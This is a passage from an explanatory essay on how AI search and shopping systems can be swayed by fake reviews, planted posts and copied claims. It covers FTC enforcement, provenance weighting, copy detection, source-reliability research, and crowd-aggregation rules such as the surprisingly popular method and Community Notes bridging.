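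That concentration looks less suspicious given the accounts' histories, which averaged four and a half years and covered 66 communities, much the same as a comparison group's. A few devoted fans of a knife could produce the same concentration as a marketing campaign, and an AI system that reads only the comments would have even less evidence than Vijeh did to tell the two apart.

### Fake reviews

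Faking ratings is tempting because shopping agents respond to small differences in them. If a product has 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, 25 fake five-star reviews will raise the average to 4.6. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a gain of that size could double GPT-4.1's chance of choosing a product.

Court and agency documents describe fraud on a much larger scale. In May 2026, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says the company created thousands of online profiles for home repair businesses that didn't exist, and wrote five-star reviews for them to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. A business with 20 one-star reviews would need 140 fake five-star reviews to reach an average of 4.5. According to the complaint, the profiles diverted tens of thousands of people, and in many cases no technician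 came.

Another case concerned TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly helped children grow taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on its website. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, adds that the company allegedly bought more than 150 fake social media profiles. One of the employees' reviews described a parent who measured a 13-year-old daughter and found she had grown an inch. A system that favoured reviews with measurements would have given this one extra weight.

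Neither case includes evidence that an AI system repeated the reviews. A shopping agent that read TruHeight's website would have had no obvious way to recognise them as fake. That is a reason to expect AI systems to repeat fake reviews, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### From summary to purchase

An AI summary can change what people want to buy even when every review is genuine. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that language model summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of cases. They then asked 70 people to read either reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews.

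People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The paper describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers chose examples where the summary had drastically changed the framing, such as from negative to positive.

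The average effect of AI summaries must therefore be smaller. If a quarter of summaries changed the framing this much and the rest had no effect, the overall increase would be about 8 points. Even that is probably too high, since most changes are less extreme and some go from positive to negative. Participants also only stated an intention and spent no money. The models were mostly small or old, and the only closed one was GPT-3.5-turbo.

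This experiment tests framing, not popularity, so it doesn't show whether the summaries changed what readers thought other buyers felt. Summaries could easily do this, because they often turn particular opinions into a general statement that reads like common knowledge. Reddit Answers does so when it drops commenters' first-person wording.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how AI summaries affect readers' estimates of majority opinion. An experiment could give some people 100 product reviews, 60 of them favourable, and give others an AI summary of those reviews, then ask both groups what share of reviewers liked the product. Some summaries would state the 60%, while others would say "most reviewers" or leave the number out. If readers of the vaguer summaries guessed 80%, those summaries would have inflated perceived approval by 20 percentage points.

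Faked popularity might also gain influence by passing through an AI answer. In Hoq and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines swayed participants, while like counts had no significant effect on their beliefs. A reader who would ignore 1,000 fake likes may therefore accept a chatbot's answer that was influenced by them. No experiment has yet traced a fake signal from a web page through a model to a reader.

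### When an answer feeds its own sources

An AI answer can also make its sources more popular. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer that cites the forum post about the Alder. If 1% of them follow the link and 5% of those visitors upvote the post, it gains five votes. Some visitors may also repeat the claim elsewhere. The next time someone asks about bicycle lights, the system finds more votes on the post and more pages repeating its claim, although nobody has measured how long any of the lights run.

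How far this goes depends on the number of new citations that each citation eventually causes. If that number is g, one original citation leads to

1 + g + g² + g³ + ... = 1/(1 − g)

citations in total, as long as g is below 1. With a g of 0.2, the total is 1.25, and the loop hardly matters. With a g of 0.8, the total is 5. If g is 1 or more, the citations keep growing until something else stops them, such as a lack of new readers.

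I know of no measurement of g, but researchers have measured some of the steps in the chain. Experiments that up-voted comments and Stack Overflow questions at random show that attention can create more attention and more content, but the attention in those experiments didn't come from an AI answer.

DFRLab's figures show that many more Pravda articles entered Common Crawl, an archive from which models may learn. But DFRLab attributes this partly to the way the network guides web crawlers to its pages, so the increase could have happened without AI answers. A proper test would have an AI search tool choose at random which of two equally good sources to cite, and would then compare the sources' visits, votes and later citations.

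Marketers' incentives create a second loop. The more often chatbots cite Reddit, the more marketers gain by planting posts there, and chatbots can then cite those posts. This loop could run even if no reader clicked on a link. It could also weaken itself if enough advertising drove away the people whose candid opinions made Reddit worth citing.

### Rules against fake reviews and followers

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six kinds of conduct that it prohibits:

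- creating, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection
- company-controlled websites that pose as independent review sites
- suppressing reviews, for instance by showing mostly positive ones and implying that they are representative
- buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers, likes and views

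Courts can impose penalties of more than $53,000 per violation.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) bans buying fake followers and other fake indicators only if the buyer knew or should have known that they were fake, and if they "materially misrepresent" the buyer's "influence or importance for a commercial purpose". The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover political propaganda such as Pravda's.

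A second limit matters more for AI systems. According to BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators*, the FTC decided not to cover metrics that give content an algorithmic advantage but aren't visible to the public. Automated clicks that raise a page's rank in a search index could therefore fall outside the rule, even though they might influence an AI answer more than a visible like count would.

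The FTC may find it easier to act against planted Reddit posts. In the TruHeight case, it objected to automated profiles that posed as real users and commented on the company's own pages. It could perhaps use a similar argument against a company whose employees pose as satisfied customers on a forum, though it would first have to find out who wrote the posts.

Enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. That month, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that the agency had withdrawn its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating consumer reviews. The firm calls such a reversal exceptionally rare. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) describes January 2026 settlements in a case about a business that promised guaranteed profits, where the allegations included violations of the reviews rule.

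The TruHeight case followed in April 2026. The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two owners can't afford the full amount, so the order suspends the rest once they have paid $750,000. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, that comes to $250 each, though the payment also settles the claims about children's height. The government sued Premium Home Service in May and is seeking civil penalties.

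The largest settlement is with the fashion retailer Shein. On November 24, 2026, the FTC announced that Shein would pay $100 million over allegations that included suppressing negative reviews and misleading shoppers about shipping times. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that Shein admits no liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. That report doesn't mention the reviews rule. On December 3, Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*, still described the settlement as proposed.

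Hiding reviews can distort a rating as much as inventing them. A product with 70 five-star reviews and 30 one-star reviews averages 3.8 stars. If the shop hides 20 of the one-star reviews, the average rises to 4.5. Every review still on the page is genuine, so a shopping agent that checked each one for signs of fraud would find nothing wrong.

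## Weighting claims by their origin and track record

Even after a platform has removed the fake reviews and planted posts it can find, an aggregating system still has to decide how to count the rest. Provenance weighting gives each claim a weight that depends on where it came from and how often that origin has been right before. Repetition adds nothing. The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract each claim. Break the retrieved pages into single statements that are either true or false, such as "the Birch runs longer than the Alder on one charge".
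2. Trace copies. Link every repost, reprint and rewrite to the page where the claim first appeared.
3. Count each origin once, however many pages carry its claim.
4. Estimate how often each origin is right about this subject.
5. Check the primary record. If a page cites a register, a measurement or a dataset, open it and see whether it supports the claim.
6. Combine the weights into a probability.

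Most existing systems carry out only two or three of these steps.

### Forty reposts, one record and one test

Suppose someone posts on a forum that the Alder light runs longer than the Birch, and forty other accounts repost it. A standards agency has measured both, and its public register lists a longer run time for the Birch. The Birch also ran longer in a hobbyist's bench test. Each origin gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of its accuracy p, as each voter does in Shapley and Grofman's rule.

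| Evidence | Favours | Raw count | Origins | Accuracy | Weight per origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post and 40 reposts | Alder | 41 | 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Official record | Birch | 1 | 1 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Independent test | Birch | 1 | 1 | 95% | 2.94 |

The Alder leads by 41 to 2 in a raw count, but the Birch leads by 5.14 to 0.41 after weighting by provenance. The difference of 4.74 corresponds to odds of 114 to 1 for the Birch, or a probability of 99.1%.

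Knowing the accuracies doesn't help unless the system also traces the posts to their origin. A system that gave each of the 41 posts a weight of 0.41 would put the odds at about 97,000 to 1 in favour of the Alder.

The answer is less sensitive to the accuracies. If the register were right only 70% of the time and the test 80%, the odds would still favour the Birch by about 6 to 1. But if 12 of the 40 reposters had run rough tests of their own, each 60% accurate, the Alder would be slightly ahead. The system therefore needs to determine whether the reposters checked anything, which is rarely clear from a repost.

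Opening the register could also change the result. If the agency only printed the manufacturers' figures, then the manufacturers are the origin and the 90% no longer applies.

### Scoring sources without an answer key

The accuracies in the example were given. In practice, a system usually has many sources that disagree and no list of right answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979, for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients. In its simplest form, it works like this:

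1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. Guess the true answer to each question with a weighted vote.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its answers are true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

(Dawid and Skene's own version estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake.) The method works because independent sources that are usually right tend to agree, while their mistakes tend to differ.

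*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates weighting sources by their track record with an example in which sources state where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five, while sources 2 and 3 make mistakes. A vote among the three gets four scientists right and ties on the fifth. On those four, source 1 is right every time, source 2 three times and source 3 twice. Giving source 1 more weight therefore breaks the tie correctly.

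Adding sources 4 and 5, which copy source 3, gives source 3's answers a majority for all five scientists, although it is right about only two. If the method takes the majority answers as true in the first round, it scores source 3 at 100% and source 1 at 40%, when source 3 is actually 40% accurate and source 1 is 100% accurate. The method rewards whichever source has the most copies, and the next round reinforces the error by giving source 3 even more weight.

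If a question has n equally likely wrong answers, a source's weight is ln(np/(1 − p)), which reduces to the earlier formula when n is 1. With ten wrong answers, a source that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 1.90, because it gives the right answer far more often than any particular wrong one.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Dong and colleagues add a step to detect copying. Two good sources will agree on many true answers even if neither has copied the other. They are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

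Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities for a single question:

| What the two sources do | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
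| Give the same false answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Give different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 20 shared correct answers. Since the mistakes aren't labeled, the system has to estimate truth, accuracy and copying together, and account for copying starting in the first round. The method still counts a fraction of a suspected copier's vote, equal to the probability that the copier arrived at that answer independently.

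Dong and colleagues tested this on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Adjusted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar author lists supporting each other | 89% |

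Adjusting for copying helped more than weighting by accuracy. The combined method and the plain vote disagreed on 143 books. The combined method was right on 119 of them and the plain vote on 15.

The bookstores that others copied most weren't especially accurate. Ten stores each appeared to have more than ten copiers, and a vote among those ten was right only 58% of the time, worse than a vote among all the stores. One of the ten, Caiman, would have ranked first by how often other sites repeat a store's listings. It had about 17 likely copiers and an estimated accuracy of 55%.

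This kind of copy detection needs two sources that have made claims about many of the same items. Of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Two forum accounts that have both posted about one bicycle light give the method almost no data to compare.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes also fails to detect copying when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to find. This does little harm while the source is right, but in the rare cases when it is wrong, all its copies will count as confirmation.

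Another obstacle is that looking for copies makes the calculation ten to a hundred times slower or more, even with 55 sources and 16,000 items, according to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015).

### Scoring the web by its facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google applied the guess-and-score method to the web. Programs extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than 2 billion pages. The researchers then estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

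At this scale, many apparent errors come from the programs that extract claims from pages rather than from the pages themselves. In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read the pages, but some programs make mistakes, and American and Kenyan end up with 12 extractions each. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs separately from that of the pages. A system that uses a language model to extract claims faces the same problem, since it could lower its rating of an accurate source that the model misread.

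The accuracy scores had almost no relationship with PageRank, Google's measure of how many links a page attracts and how important the linking pages are. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also hand-checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. For simple facts, popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, and a system can find accurate sites that few people link to.

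The method also gave some sites high scores for trivial statements, such as a Hindi film site's repeated claim that its films were in Hindi. A propagandist could fill a site with statements like these to earn a high score before publishing a lie. The method had no protection against copying either, because the researchers couldn't make copy detection work for billions of sources.

### Telling a language model what to trust

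Early attempts to apply this idea to language models used credibility labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labeled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility, based on its relevance, age and source. In one test, models answered four-option questions about the news after reading a set of articles, three-quarters of which were fabricated. ChatGPT scored 23% without labels, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 41% with them. But the labels lowered Llama-2-70B's score from 43% to 28%.

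Training made the labels much more useful. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples with explanations that took credibility into account. Their Mistral-7B scored 61% on the same test, compared with 32% for the standard version given the same labels. The labels in the training examples reflected only relevance, so the model had learned to use credibility labels in general. However, the test labels were unrealistically accurate, because the researchers knew which articles were fabricated. The result shows that a model can learn to follow accurate labels, but not where such labels would come from.

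*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the guess-and-score method to estimate how reliable each source is. A language model answers a set of questions separately for each source, using only that source's documents, and says "I don't know" if the documents contain nothing relevant. The system scores the sources by cross-checking these answers. When a user asks a question, the system consults the few most reliable sources that have relevant documents and takes a vote among their answers, weighted by reliability.

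In one example, two sources give November 2018 as the date a television series returned, and a third gives November 2017. An unweighted vote picks 2018. The system had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, so it correctly picks 2017.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News.

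| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Breaking news account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These estimates are close, but the politicians' claims all came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the news search may have returned fact-checkers' verdicts on them. The system judged claims from the breaking news account with 80% accuracy, compared with 93% to 95% for the politicians, because fewer outlets had covered the account's claims. Hwang and colleagues expect specialised topics to be hard for the same reason. They also warn that a reliable account can suddenly publish falsehoods if someone hacks it.

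The estimator doesn't check for copies, so copied errors could distort its results as they distort the basic method's. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to have the same weakness, because it estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with other documents, and forty reposts would agree with each other perfectly.

More recent evidence suggests that models don't weigh reliability well unless something prompts them to. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them what figure a named news source had given and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at revising their answers more for more reliable sources. A source's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger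 and newer models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

The experiment varied the source independently of the claim's accuracy, so the models lost nothing by ignoring the source. Ignoring it would matter on the real web, where reliable sources are right more often. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source's reliability first, improved some of the scores. But in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19 when it assessed how trustworthy the documents were before rewriting its answers.

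Language models can still outperform the older methods at combining sources. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini conflicting records about books, films and flights, and its best results beat four traditional methods on all three datasets. This may have little to do with weighing sources, because the model can recognise that "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" are the same person, while the traditional methods treat the two names as different answers. The model may also have known many of the authors and directors already.

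### Removing copies before the model reads them

A system can show a model only one report from each origin instead of asking it to discount copies. This needs no access to the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning a model to resist repetition. Metales and colleagues tested this filtering by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. Software grouped the articles that appeared to be copies, and a model then judged each claim from either all the reports or only the earliest one in each group.

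| Share of claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Lies in copied articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

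The reduction for copied articles looks better than it should because the researchers had used the same software to find those articles. The results for rewritten articles don't have this problem.

Comparing the wording of articles didn't detect any of the rewrites. The researchers instead treated an article as a copy if less than 40% of its names, dates, numbers and quotations were missing from an earlier article. In a separate test, this method identified 91% of the rewrites by phi4, a language model, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

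Without the copies, Llama 3.2 accepted ten percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had also made the model more likely to accept those. The last row of the table shows a limit for both models, since there is no copy to find when two sources agree on a lie and write it up separately.

A simple rule that accepts any claim with two separate origins is fragile too. Suppose a detector catches each copy 92% of the time and a liar publishes ten copies. The detector has a 57% chance of missing at least one, which would then look like a second origin. Adding up weights is less sensitive to missed copies. With 40 reposts, the same detector would miss about three, and the odds in the bicycle example would still favour the Birch by about 34 to 1.

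Search assistants in everyday use often cite copies of the same information as if they were independent sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. All had passed an automated correctness check, but in 85 (33%) the cited pages didn't provide independent support. Another 32 omitted conflicts between sources.

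The researchers trained a small model to grade answers on how independent their sources were and how well the answers handled conflicts. Training raised its accuracy on their benchmark from 38% to 84%. They then used its grades to train another model to write answers from fixed search results. A separate judge placed 40% of that model's answers in the top three of seven grades, up from 19%. These grades measure how well an answer uses its sources, so a false answer can still get a high grade.

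*Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows its method from Islamic scholarship, in which scholars traditionally judge a report about the Prophet by examining each person in the chain that passed it on. The paper's system grades every link in a claim's chain and raises the grade of a weak chain only if an independent chain supports it. Chains that share an original source or a family of language models don't count as independent. The grade correctly stayed the same in eight test cases. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test chains that were weak for natural reasons.

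### What a signed credential establishes

Tracing would be easier if files carried their own history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file such as a photo, recording or document. They can record when and where someone created the file, which tools have modified it and whether AI was involved. A standard credential must at least record whether its maker created the file from scratch or opened an existing one for editing.

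According to C2PA's explainer, a credential shows that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signature is valid and trusted, but not that the information in the record is "true". If the hobbyist photographs a stopwatch beside the Birch, a credential can help show that the photo came from a particular camera and that someone later cropped it, but not that the battery was full when the test began.

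Confirming the origin is still useful. If one in ten pages that claim to reproduce the agency's register is a forgery that names the wrong light, such a page is right 81% of the time instead of 90%, and its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.3. A valid signature from the agency would bring the ratio back to about 9, but no higher, because the agency can still be wrong.

The history may also have gaps. If someone edits a file without updating its credential, a later editor can add a new one, and C2PA (2025) says that trust can then depend on who signed the new one. A reader who has never heard of the signer still has to estimate the reliability of an unknown source. A missing credential isn't evidence of a lie, since honest people may use tools that don't support the standard.

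### Does this just favour institutions?

Critics could object that provenance weighting replaces a bias towards popular sources with a bias towards official ones, because institutions have long track records and staff who can sign documents. A new website has neither, even if its claims are correct.

This is a fair criticism of systems that score sources by type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a document's relevance by a fixed weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.35 for unknown sources. If the hobbyist's page counts as user-generated and has a relevance of 0.9, it scores 0.36 and ranks below a government page with a relevance of only 0.5, which scores 0.45. The paper describes the weights as assumptions about health information and doesn't claim they're optimal. In another field,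 they could give a low rank to the only page whose author had measured anything.

Restricting a system to approved sources has a similar drawback. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a curated collection is easier to trust but can't cover every question, while the open web covers almost everything but its quality is uneven.

Weighting sources by their measured accuracy is easier to defend than weighting them by type or reputation. *Knowledge-Based Trust* found accurate sites with few links to them, which would rank low by popularity and might rank no higher by prestige. But measured accuracy can also favour established views. *Knowledge-Based Trust* got much better results when it set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of giving every source the same score. A source that disagreed with Freebase,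 even correctly, would have started at a disadvantage.

Estimating reliability by subject helps with part of the problem. DART, one of the traditional methods that Kucuk and colleagues tested, gives each source a separate score for each field. The hobbyist could then score highly on bicycle lights without having published on anything else, and a famous newspaper could score poorly on them. But dividing a track record by subject leaves less evidence for each score. In the *Knowledge-Based Trust* data, 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts even without this division.

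A system should therefore treat a source with no record as uncertain rather than unreliable. It could assume that each new source got six of ten earlier claims right, which gives an estimated accuracy of 60% and a weight of 0.41. If the hobbyist then gets nine of ten checked claims right, the estimate rises to 15 out of 20, or 75%, and the weight to 1.10. After 38 correct claims out of 40, the estimate is 88% and the weight is 1.99, nearly as much as the official register's. The answer can also state the uncertainty, for example by saying that one test favours the Birch and nobody has repeated it.

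Pan and colleagues propose labelling doubtful sources, which at least keeps them available to the model. A filter would remove them along with any correct information they contain.

The most direct way to answer the objection is to check the claim itself. If someone else repeats the hobbyist's test with the same accuracy and gets the same result, that adds another 2.94 to the Birch's total, no matter how obscure the hobbyist is. But many claims are hard to check, and some, such as an account of a private conversation, involve no test that anyone could repeat. For these claims, a new source will still count for less than an established one, even when it is right.

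## Keeping well-supported minority views in the answer

A system can weigh its sources well and still give a one-sided answer, because dissenting evidence may be lost at several stages before or after the weighing. A safeguard at one stage doesn't restore evidence lost at another.

| Stage | How dissent disappears | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting judgements | People see other answers and move towards them | Record every answer before anyone sees another |
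| Voting | The larger side wins, whatever the smaller side knows | The "surprisingly popular" rule, or bridging |
| Retrieval | Downvoted or unusual pages never reach the model | Separate searches for opposing views |
| Discussion | Agents give up correct answers to join the majority | Minority reports |
| Summary | "Most sources agree" replaces the exception | A rule for which dissent to keep |

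### Answering before seeing other answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two.

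When students saw other estimates, their own converged. The group's combined estimate didn't get significantly closer to the truth, yet the students became more confident. Their estimates also shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of the group's range than before, which would have made someone consulting the group more likely to look for it in the wrong place.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how this can happen. With all errors squared,

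average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity of the estimates

Suppose the Birch light runs for 10 hours, and four people guess 6, 8, 12 and 18. Their average guess is 11. The average squared error of the individual guesses is 22, of which 1 is the squared error of the group's average and 21 is the diversity of the guesses, measured as their variance. After comparing guesses, the four move to 10.5, 11, 11 and 11.5. Each is now closer to the truth, and the average squared error has fallen to about 1.1. But the group's average is still 11, and the true value now lies outside the range of guesses.

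Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that sharing information had improved the students' individual estimates. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but pointed out that individual error has to fall if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. They called the result "collective tunnel vision". Both sides seem right. Influence helps someone who asks only one member of the group, but it removes the disagreement that would have warned someone who asks all twelve to be careful.

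Other experiments found that interaction can also improve the group's answer. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) had people make independent estimates, discuss them online and then estimate again. The second estimates were more accurate. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* describes an experiment in which communication improved group estimates in decentralised networks but made them worse in centralised ones, where a few people have most of the influence.

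In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Centralised influence tended to make group estimates more accurate when the first guesses included a few enormous ones, and less accurate when they didn't. A few wild guesses can distort a simple average, and an influential person is unlikely to make one. Taking the median also protects against wild guesses, and it requires no discussion. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of murders was 198, while the average first guess was 838 and the median was 170.

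The information people exchange may matter more than who has influence. The Zurich students exchanged only numbers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, let 125 groups of four talk in a chatroom. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of the same four people's first guesses. Groups that broke the problem into parts, for example by comparing a tower to a building with a known number of floors, were more accurate than groups that mostly swapped numbers. That correlation was weak (−0.20). However, in a second experiment they assigned the methods at random, and breaking the problem down gave more accurate answers than combining first guesses.

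An aggregating system can combine independence with discussion by storing everyone's first answers, letting people or models exchange reasons, and then storing their final answers as well. If twelve first answers varied widely and the final ones agree, the system should look for the argument that changed people's minds. If it finds none, it should place little extra confidence in the agreement.

### Answers that are more popular than people expected

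Even if everyone answers alone, the people who know better may be outnumbered. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that more people chose than the group predicted.

Suppose a survey asks whether the Alder runs longer than the Birch.

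| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| No | 35% | 25% | +10 points |

"No" wins, although it lost the vote by nearly two to one.

To see why this might be sensible, imagine that the Alder is the more famous brand, so most people will name it whichever light is better. If the Alder lasts longer, 85% will say yes. If the Birch lasts longer, only 65% will say yes, because some people will have heard about the bench test. Respondents know these two figures but not which case they are in, so they predict something in between. If they start out almost undecided, those who answer yes should predict about 77% and those who answer no about 71%, for an average of 75%. The actual share is 65%, so the Birch must last longer.

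In one of Prelec and colleagues' experiments, most people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who disagreed, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. Weighting answers by confidence wouldn't have helped, because both sides were about equally confident.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the rule had few chances to overturn the majority.

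The surprisingly popular rule can also correct a kind of double counting. Art professionals know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so each of them leans towards a low price. When a work was worth $100,000, an individual professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every panellist. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes were enough for a high price.

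### When the surprisingly popular answer is wrong

The rule needs a minority with relevant knowledge. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) applied it to students' forecasts of 216 American football games. Individually, the students did little better than chance. The rule was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the majority. Among students who scored in the top fifth on a football quiz, the rule did slightly better than the majority (60.2% against 59.0%), a difference of only two or three games.

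For 110 races in the 2018 US elections, the rule again did slightly better than the majority among people who had done well on a quiz (82.7% against 79.6%), but worse among people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable (71.8% against 77.3%). These differences also amount to only a few races each, but they are a reason to test people's knowledge before relying on the rule.

The rule also doesn't require an answer to have a minimum share of votes. Suppose 5% of people think the Moon landings were faked, but the average prediction is that 2% do. The conspiracy theory is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it. The rule's mathematical guarantee assumes that people take sensible account of the evidence when making their predictions, and they may not do so for fringe beliefs.

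Prelec and colleagues warn that people can manipulate the outcome by submitting dishonest predictions. If 1,000 honest people answered the survey about the lights, 101 fake respondents could make "yes" win by voting for the Alder and predicting that nobody else would. Reversing a majority vote of 650 to 350 would take 301 fake respondents. One remedy is to pay people according to a formula that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions, but this is hardly practical for an anonymous forum. An AI search tool also can't apply the rule to existing upvotes, because the voters didn't predict how many others would upvote.

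The surprisingly popular rule needs predictions of how others will answer, which can be estimated for a panel of language models from how often the models have agreed in the past. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this in a simulation of four agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions. A majority vote was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 79.9%. Ai and colleagues argue that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. However, their simulated agents made mistakes independently, unlike real models, so there was no shared misconception for the rule to correct.

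Ai and colleagues' method, the inverse surprisingly popular rule, uses the prediction each agent would have implied if it had given a different answer. It was right 90.5% of the time in the simulation. With four real models on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, the gain was smaller, from 89.3% for a majority vote to 90.0%. Weighting the models by accuracies estimated without an answer key reached 90.4%. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the majority vote. Methods like these therefore recover some correct minority answers but miss most of them.

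### Agreement across camps

Another way to count votes gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, which X uses to attach corrections to posts, works this way. Users write notes, and other users rate whether they are helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the system used majority rule until March 2022, when it switched to a "bridging" algorithm. Meta has since modelled its own programme on Community Notes.

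The algorithm fits this equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)
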